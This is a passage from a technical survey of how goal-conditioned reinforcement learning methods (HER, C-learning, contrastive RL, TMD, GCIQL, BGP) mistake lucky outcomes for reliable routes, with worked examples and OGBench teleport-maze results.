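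The weights can become very large, so the paper caps w at 2 in most of its tasks and at 50 in the others. It describes the cap as ignoring goals beyond a certain horizon, and reports that the exact value had little effect. But the value could matter a lot when the agent must choose between a quick gamble and a slow, safe detour. If g makes up only 1 per cent of the random states, the correct ratios are 25 for the gamble and 59 for the detour. A cap of 2 changes them to 3.0 and 1.2, so the agent gambles. With a cap of 1/(1 − γ) = 10, which the paper suggests as a rule of thumb, the ratios are 4.8 and 5.9, so the agent takes the detour.

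### How many hindsight goals Q-learning can tolerate

C-learning closely resembles a form of Q-learning that relabels some transitions with the next state and the rest with a random state. The target is 1 for a next-state goal and γQ(s′, a′, g) for a random goal. Eysenbach and colleagues derived two predictions from the comparison. The first is that Q-learning underestimates the probabilities of future states. The second concerns the relabelled share h, here the share of next-state goals. C-learning gives next states a weight of 1 − γ and random states a weight of 1 + γw, and w averages 1, so they expected Q-learning to work best at

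h = (1 − γ) / 2

The share of relabelled goals is 5 per cent for γ = 0.9 and 0.5 per cent for γ = 0.99, far below the usual 80 per cent in HER. These shares are not fully comparable with HER's, since its "future" strategy also picks goals from further ahead.

Applied to the gamble example, with g again making up 42 per cent of the random states, this form of Q-learning has the following fixed points:

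| Relabelled share h | Gamble | Detour | Detour ÷ gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 1.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 2.16 |
| True values | 0.25 | 0.59 | 2.36 |

At h = 0.8 the agent gambles. At h = 0.05 both estimates are too low, consistent with the first prediction, but their ratio is nearly correct.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the predictions on a 5-by-5 grid. The agent observed its position with random noise, which made the states continuous but still let them calculate exactly where the agent would go. They scaled each method's predictions to add up to 1 and measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Q-learning's error was more than three times C-learning's when the data came from the policy under evaluation, and C-learning's error was 14 per cent lower than Q-learning's when the data came from another policy.

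They then varied the relabelled share, using five random seeds for each value. Q-learning did best near the predicted share across a range of γ values. It was less accurate than a uniform guess when the share was badly chosen, and less accurate than C-learning even at its best share. Before scaling, its predictions summed to less than 1, especially at small h, where it performed best. In a separate maze task, a good choice of share halved the agent's final distance from its goal.

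These results support the claim that hindsight goals distort Q-learning's predictions, but they do not isolate the error due to chance in the outcomes of actions, because every move on the grid had its intended effect. The randomness came from the policy's choice of actions and the noise in the observations.

On eight simulated robot tasks, C-learning matched the best of several Q-learning methods, including HER with the "final" strategy, and it did substantially better on the Sawyer arm manipulation tasks. For two of those, pushing an object and opening a drawer, Eysenbach and colleagues had to mix in states that followed in recorded episodes. This reduces variance but makes the estimates depend partly on what older policies did.

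### Experience from policies with many goals

Contrastive RL, which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2022, relies entirely on following states from recorded episodes. One network turns a state and action into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a goal. The method multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score, which training pushes towards the logarithm of the ratio. The correct scores in the gamble example are −0.52 for the gamble and 0.34 for the detour. The method is simple and fast because it uses the following states of the other examples in a batch as the random states.

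However, the recorded episodes come from agents with many different goals, so the score reflects how likely an average of their policies is to reach g, not how likely the agent is to reach g when it aims for it. Suppose 60 per cent of the recorded detours came from agents that aimed for one of the intermediate states and stopped there. Only the other 40 per cent continued towards g, so p₊ for the detour falls to 0.4 × 0.59 = 0.24. For the gamble, p₊ stays at 0.25 because the outcome depends only on chance, so the agent chooses the gamble.

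The method estimates the gamble correctly but underrates the reliable route. This error is not hindsight bias, and it could also occur between two routes in a deterministic environment. C-learning's single-transition version avoids it because w uses the action the policy would choose for g.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that contrastive RL improves the policy, but the proof requires a filter that deletes any example whose recorded actions are much more or much less likely under the original goal than under the reached one. With a filter tolerance of ε, the new policy can still be worse than the old one by up to 2γε/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 1.8. No policy can earn more than 1, so at this γ the guarantee is informative only for ε below about 0.06. The filter sometimes hurt performance, and Eysenbach and colleagues left it out of their main experiments.

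The filter could also bring hindsight bias back. In an earlier example, the agent gambled with probability 0.4 when it aimed for g and 0.8 when it aimed for the trap. In an episode aimed at g, a strict filter would reject a fall, because the agent would have been twice as likely to gamble if the trap had been its goal, but it would keep a success. If training also discarded the random state paired with the fall, only successes would remain.

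In tests with five random seeds, contrastive RL did better than HER on most tasks. It was the only method that learned to move an object from one bin to another, and it did best on both pushing tasks. Using camera images, it succeeded less than half the time on two Sawyer tasks, but none of the other methods made any progress on them. None of these tasks was designed to penalize reliance on luck.

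*Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach, 2023) returned to learning from single transitions but replaced the yes-or-no classifier with a ranking. Its method, TD InfoNCE, learns to pick out the state that followed an action from a set of N states. Ranking alone does not determine the scale of each action's ratios. Tripling all the gamble's ratios would leave their order unchanged but raise its ratio for g from 0.60 to 1.8, above the detour's 1.41. When estimating the ratios, the method therefore divides them by their average over random states, which should be 1.

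Zheng and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, a variant with exact averages converges to the correct probabilities. They report that TD InfoNCE achieved a median twofold improvement in success rate over earlier methods and worked better in stochastic environments. On small problems with a separate estimate for each state, it needed up to 1,500 times less data than the version that uses whole episodes.

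### Distances when transitions are random

Some methods instead learn a temporal distance, a measure of how long it takes to get from one state to another. Their appeal is the triangle inequality:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, m) + d(m, g)

If the agent has travelled from s to m in one episode and from m to g in another, this inequality limits the distance from s to g even though no recorded trip covers the whole route. Combining parts of different trips is called stitching.

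Chance makes such a distance hard to define. A method that treats every recorded transition as an available link would place g one step from s, because the gamble worked at least once. The detour takes six steps, so the agent would gamble, repeating HER's mistake without any relabelling. Average travel time does not work either, because an agent in the trap never arrives.

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, base the distance on probabilities. Their successor distance is

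d(s, g) = min log [ p(g | g) / p(g | s) ]

where the minimum is over policies, and p is the future-state probability with the current time included. The numerator accounts for how long the agent remains at g, and it makes the distance from any state to itself zero. They prove that the result satisfies the triangle inequality even when transitions are random.

If the agent can stay at g, the numerator is 1. The distance combines delay and risk on one scale. With γ = 0.9, a step that always works has a length of −log 0.9 = 0.105, and the detour has a length of 0.63. The gamble's length is −log(0.9 × 0.25) = 1.49, about the same as 14 certain steps. In the example with two risky steps, each step has a length of 0.80, for a total of 1.60.

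Contrastive learning on recorded episodes gives this distance for the policies that collected the data, so abandoned detours would still distort it. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Temporal Metric Distillation (TMD), which starts from the contrastive distance and adds three constraints. One is the triangle inequality, which the network's structure guarantees. Another sets the distance from a state to any action available there to zero. Together, these two make the distance from s to g no longer than the distance after the best action. This bound replaces the maximum in Q-learning.

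The third constraint deals with chance:

exp(−d(s, a, g)) = γ × average over s′ of exp(−d(s′, g))

For the gamble, exp(−d) is 1 at g and 0 in the trap, so the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.25 and the distance is again 1.49. Averaging the distances would give the gamble an infinite distance, because the trap is infinitely far from g. Using the shortest distance would give the gamble the same distance as a step certain to reach g.

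TMD learns this average from one recorded outcome at a time. Its loss for a sampled outcome is exp(d − d′) − d, where d is the current estimate and d′ is the distance through that outcome. The average loss is smallest when exp(−d) equals the average of exp(−d′), as the constraint requires. TMD also corrects the abandoned detours, because each of their steps has a length of 0.105 no matter what goal the agent was pursuing at the time.

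Myers and colleagues prove that TMD converges to the optimal successor distance if the data cover every state and action. The proof applies the constraints exactly and repeatedly, while the practical version adds them to the contrastive loss with a fixed weight. Myers and colleagues choose that weight according to how much stitching and randomness they expect, so using TMD well requires some knowledge of the environment. In a large maze where a simulated humanoid had to combine parts of recorded trips, TMD succeeded in 23 per cent of attempts and contrastive RL in 4 per cent. TMD also outperformed contrastive RL in mazes with random teleporters.

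Few methods model chance this explicitly. *GTRL* (2026) notes that research on reaching goals from a fixed dataset has traditionally assumed deterministic dynamics unless it states otherwise, and defines temporal distance as the smallest number of steps to the goal. Under that definition, the gamble puts the goal one step away, whatever the odds of success. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) compares learning from whole episodes with learning from single transitions, but only in deterministic environments, so it doesn't show which handles lucky outcomes better.

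## Teleporter mazes: how recent offline methods handle luck

The "teleport" mazes in *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) are among the few tests of goal-reaching methods that penalize relying on luck. *OGBench* is a benchmark for offline learning, where the agent trains on a fixed dataset and cannot collect new experience. The data contain no rewards or original goals, so the method assigns every training goal afterwards.

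None of the six methods that came with the benchmark succeeded in more than 53 per cent of attempts in a teleport maze. In 2026, a planner that looks for places where chance decides the route succeeded in at least 90 per cent.

### The design of the mazes

A teleport maze is the same size as the benchmark's deterministic "large" maze but contains two black holes. An agent that enters a black hole comes out of one of three white holes with equal probability. One white hole is a dead end, which *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) describes as a walled-off pocket that the agent can enter only by teleporting and can never leave.

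The agent is either a point that moves in two dimensions or "Ant", a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints. In one version of the Ant task, the agent sees only small camera images. There are three kinds of dataset:

| Dataset | Content | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate | A noisy expert travels to one random goal after another | 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps |
| Stitch | Short trips of at most four cells, which the agent must learn to combine | 5,000 episodes of 200 steps |
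| Explore (Ant only) | Very noisy movement in a random direction that changes every ten steps | 10,000 episodes of 500 steps |

Each maze has five pairs of start and goal positions for evaluation. Park and colleagues ran 50 attempts per pair at each of the last three checkpoints, which gives 750 attempts per trained agent. They averaged the results over eight random seeds, or four for agents that use images.

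An agent that relies on the black holes will succeed fairly often. Suppose one white hole is close to the goal, another puts the agent back in the open maze, and the third traps it in the pocket. An agent that teleports only once succeeds a third of the time. If it returns to the black hole whenever it lands in the open maze, its success rate x satisfies x = 1/3 + x/3, so x is 1/2. If both open exits lead to the goal, it succeeds two thirds of the time. A score of 40 or 50 per cent is therefore no evidence that an agent has learned to avoid the teleporters.

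### Six methods in two mazes

The simplest of the six methods, goal-conditioned behavioural cloning (GCBC), picks a later state in the episode to serve as the goal and learns to copy the recorded action. Goal-conditioned implicit value learning (GCIVL) estimates a value V(s, g) for each state and goal, then copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led to states with higher estimated value. GCIQL also learns Q-values, so it can compare actions.

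Quasimetric RL (QRL) learns a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. It gives every recorded transition a length of about one step and makes all other distances as large as these constraints allow. CRL stands for contrastive RL. Hierarchical implicit Q-learning (HIQL) learns values as GCIVL does but trains two policies, one that picks a subgoal several steps ahead and one that picks actions to reach it.

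The table gives success rates in per cent for the navigate datasets:

| Method | Point, large | Point, teleport | Ant, large | Ant, teleport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 29 | 25 | 24 | 26 |
| GCIVL | 45 | 45 | 16 | 39 |
| GCIQL | 34 | 24 | 34 | 35 |
| QRL | 86 | 4 | 75 | 35 |
| CRL | 39 | 24 | 83 | 53 |
| HIQL | 58 | 18 | 91 | 42 |

Park and colleagues conclude that methods without a Q-function, such as HIQL and QRL, struggle more in the teleport mazes because they are too optimistic when outcomes are random. They call CRL generally robust and suggest this is because it learns from what followed in the recorded episodes. The Ant results fit this explanation, since HIQL falls by 49 points and CRL by 30. But with camera images CRL falls more, from 84 to 48, while HIQL falls from 53 to 37.

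GCIVL does not fit the account well, because it also has no Q-function but beats GCIQL in all five teleport tasks that don't use images. With the Ant explore data, for example, it scores 32 and GCIQL scores 7.

Teleporters can also help a weak method. With the Ant stitch data, GCBC scores 3 per cent in the large maze and 31 per cent in the teleport maze. With the explore data, HIQL scores 4 and 34 per cent. These agents probably cannot find their way through a long maze, but a random jump sometimes takes them near the goal.

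### Optimism from state values

GCIVL learns from pairs of states s and s′ and ignores the action between them. Its target is the reward plus the discounted value of s′. To estimate the value of the best behaviour instead of the average, it uses an expectile loss, which is a squared error with uneven weights, as in BR-MHER. The weight is κ when the target is above the current estimate and 1 − κ when it is below. If κ is 0.5, the estimate settles at the average target, and it moves toward the highest target in the data as κ approaches 1.

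This works when a better next state is the result of a better action. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 transitions from s, of which 250 lead to g and 750 to a trap. There are two possible explanations:

- The agent pressed one button 250 times, which always leads to g, and another button 750 times, which always leads to the trap. The best action is then worth 1.
- The agent pressed the same button every time, and it leads to g with probability 0.25. The best action is then worth 0.25.

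The pairs of states are identical in both cases, so GCIVL must give s the same value. If a fraction p of the transitions lead to g, that value is

V = κp / [ κp + (1 − κ)(1 − p) ]

With p = 0.25, V is 0.44 for κ = 0.7 and 0.75 for κ = 0.9, so GCIVL treats good luck as if it were a good choice.

GCIQL avoids this error by first averaging the outcomes of each action with an ordinary squared error, then applying the expectile loss to the resulting Q-values. In the first case, the two buttons get Q-values of 1 and 0, and V approaches 1 as κ increases. In the second case, the only button has a Q-value of 0.25, so V is 0.25 for any κ.

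QRL makes the same mistake in a more extreme form, like other distances that count every recorded transition as an available link.

### Hindsight goals in the same methods

Park and colleagues describe GCIQL as unbiased in stochastic environments. This is true of how it treats actions and outcomes for a fixed goal, but its training goals can depend on the outcome. GCIQL and GCIVL both draw goals from a mixture that can include later states from the same episode, and their losses have no importance weights to correct for this.

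Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, used HIQL with a mixture of 20 per cent current states, 50 per cent later states and 30 per cent random states. With this mixture, 500 of every 1,000 gambles in the gamble example would be labelled with the place where the agent landed. On average, 125 of these get the label g, and all 125 are successes. Another 300 gambles get a random goal. If a tenth of the random states are g, this adds 30 samples labelled g, of which 7.5 are successes. GCIQL's estimate for the gamble is then

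(125 + 7.5) / (125 + 30) = 0.85

The estimate is higher here than the 0.625 under HER because there are no original goals, so failures can come only from the random goals. If one random state in 100 is g, the estimate rises to 0.98.

The two kinds of optimism can occur together. The next table gives the estimated value of a state where the only recorded action is the gamble:

| Share of successes among samples labelled g | Average outcome, as in GCIQL | GCIVL, κ = 0.7 | GCIVL, κ = 0.9 |
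|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (goals independent of the outcome) | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 0.625 (as under HER) | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.85 (the mixture above) | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Each kind of optimism can by itself make the gamble look better than the detour, which is worth 0.59, so removing only one may not change what the agent does.

Luck can also affect the policy even when the values are correct. Park and colleagues found that it is usually better to train the policy only on goals from later in the same episode, except with the stitch and explore datasets. Suppose the data contain 1,000 gambles and 1,000 detours. The 250 successful gambles are labelled with the goal g, while the falls never are. The first step of a detour has six later states that could be its goal, so it is labelled g about 167 times. A policy that copies the actions labelled g, as GCBC does, would gamble 60 per cent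 of the time.

GCIVL's weighting increases this share because it gives more weight to actions that led to a better state, and a successful gamble reaches g immediately. HIQL's subgoal policy has a similar weakness. A state on the far side of a lucky teleport looks like an excellent subgoal, even though no action can reliably reach it.

### What the scores can attribute to each cause

QRL provides the clearest evidence about optimism from value learning. It learns distances from recorded transitions and goals drawn at random from the whole dataset, so hindsight goals do not affect its distances. Its fall from 86 to 4 per cent with the point agent must have another cause, and the obvious candidate is that it treats every recorded jump as a dependable link.

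But 4 per cent is far below what an agent would get from a single lucky jump. The agent may keep going back to the black hole, which eventually takes it to the pocket. QRL also uses a model that predicts a single next state and so cannot represent three possible exits.

HIQL's losses could come from either kind of optimism, or both. GCIQL should have only the hindsight kind, but it does so poorly in the large maze that its teleport scores are not very informative. CRL's value estimates should have neither kind if they are accurate, so its fall from 83 to 53 per cent with Ant suggests another problem. This could be because its training data average over agents with different goals, or because part of its policy training copies recorded actions labelled with hindsight goals.

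The benchmark was not designed to separate these causes. The methods also differ in how they derive a policy from their values, and Park and colleagues tuned that step separately for different categories of dataset. A direct test would train GCIQL with and without later states as value goals, keeping everything else the same.

Comparing the two mazes also has a weakness, because the teleporters both add risk and provide shortcuts. In a more controlled experiment, Bae and colleagues kept the walls and exits the same and varied the number of black holes from zero to four. For each version, they collected a new dataset with an expert that ignored the teleporters. With the navigate data, HIQL had a high success rate without black holes, but the rate dropped substantially as their number increased, which shows that chance lowers its success rate in an otherwise unchanged maze. With the stitch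 data, HIQL failed without black holes but succeeded about 33 per cent of the time with them, so a non-zero success rate can reflect luck rather than skill.

### Planning around places where chance decides

Bae and colleagues use the term "path mirage" for a route that looks reliable only because it sometimes worked in the data. Their method, Branch-aware Graph Planning (BGP), first trains a network to predict the next five steps from each state. BGP then picks out the states where the predictions are most uncertain, groups them into clusters and chooses one landmark from each. This places many landmarks near the teleporters.

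BGP then plans a route from landmark to landmark. The cost of going from landmark i to landmark j depends on where recorded trajectories went after j:

cost(i, j) = average of max( d(sₖ, g) − d(sᵢ, g), 0 )

Here sᵢ is a state near landmark i, sₖ is a state in one of the areas that trajectories reached after j, and d is an estimated distance to the goal. If any of those areas is a dead end, its distance is infinite and BGP removes the connection. The recorded outcomes after j are the same for every goal, so BGP accounts for a fall into the trap even though no hindsight sample pairs it with g.

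In the gamble example, BGP would remove the gamble and take the detour because one recorded dead end is enough to rule the gamble out. It wouldn't learn that the gamble succeeds a quarter of the time. BGP would avoid the gamble even if it worked 90 per cent of the time, when it would be worth 0.9 and the detour still only 0.59. OGBench doesn't penalise this caution because it measures only whether the agent arrives in time. A task in which delay lowers the reward could penalise it.

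Bae and colleagues compared BGP with several recent methods. Besides TMD, these included CGCIVL, which lowers the values of states and goals that no recorded path connects, and GAS, which searches a graph of recorded states. The table gives their success rates in the teleport mazes:

| Method | Ant, navigate | Ant, stitch | Ant, explore | Point, navigate | Point, stitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
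| TMD | 27 | 29 | 50 | 28 | 29 |
| CGCIVL | 29 | 36 | 53 | 28 | 37 |
| GAS | 39 | 39 | 32 | 17 | 6 |
| BGP | 90 | 92 | 93 | 99 | 98 |

BGP scores 99 per cent with the point agent, so all five goals have a safe route. The maze therefore does not prevent the other methods from scoring higher.

The cost formula accounts for much of BGP's advantage. BGP averaged 91 per cent on the Ant navigate and stitch data. The average fell to 44 per cent when Bae and colleagues replaced the formula with the ordinary learned distance between landmarks, and to 69 per cent when they chose landmarks at random. Graph planning alone is clearly not enough, since GAS also searches a graph and never exceeds 39 per cent.

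The scores in the table are for the best settings Bae and colleagues found for each dataset. They also simulated a search that starts with no knowledge of good settings. On the Ant navigate data, the expected success rate was 65 per cent after one evaluation episode and 84 per cent after 200. The first figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 12 to 88 per cent.

Some of their figures for older methods appear to be wrong. They list CRL at 45 and 44 per cent with the point agent, but those are GCIVL's scores in OGBench, where CRL has 24 and 4. Their TMD score with the Ant navigate data is also about half of CRL's, although Myers and colleagues reported an advantage for TMD in teleporter mazes. These discrepancies make the ranking of the older methods doubtful, but they are too small to explain BGP's lead.

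### Other planners in the teleport mazes

*Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a method that improves on HIQL only in deterministic mazes. With the Ant explore data, its success rate was 60 per cent in the medium maze, compared with 32 per cent for HIQL, and 16 per cent in the large maze, compared with 2 per cent. In the teleport maze, its success rate was 21 per cent and HIQL's was 27 per cent, but HIQL's results varied so much between seeds that this difference could be due to chance.

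The paper's explanation is close to hindsight bias. Relabelling turns later states in recorded episodes into subgoals, even when they are favourable outcomes that the agent cannot choose. The agent can replan after it teleports, but by then it may already be in the pocket.

A planner can also head for the teleporters without either kind of optimism. *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026) uses a learned distance that is the same in both directions, so black holes and white holes are placed close together even though the agent can travel only one way between them. If the goal is near a white hole, the agent heads for a black hole and risks getting trapped. A low score in a teleport maze may thus reflect a poor representation of one-way links.

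### HER in a standard software library

Many users of HER rely on an existing implementation. The HER documentation page for Stable Baselines3, a widely used reinforcement learning library, opens with warnings about software requirements, such as how the environment must supply its goals and compute rewards, but none about random outcomes.

By default, an older version of Stable Baselines3 used the usual "future" strategy with four hindsight goals per original goal, as in the gamble example. The other named settings controlled when to relabel and how long an episode could last. None of them corrected for chance, whether by importance weighting or another method.
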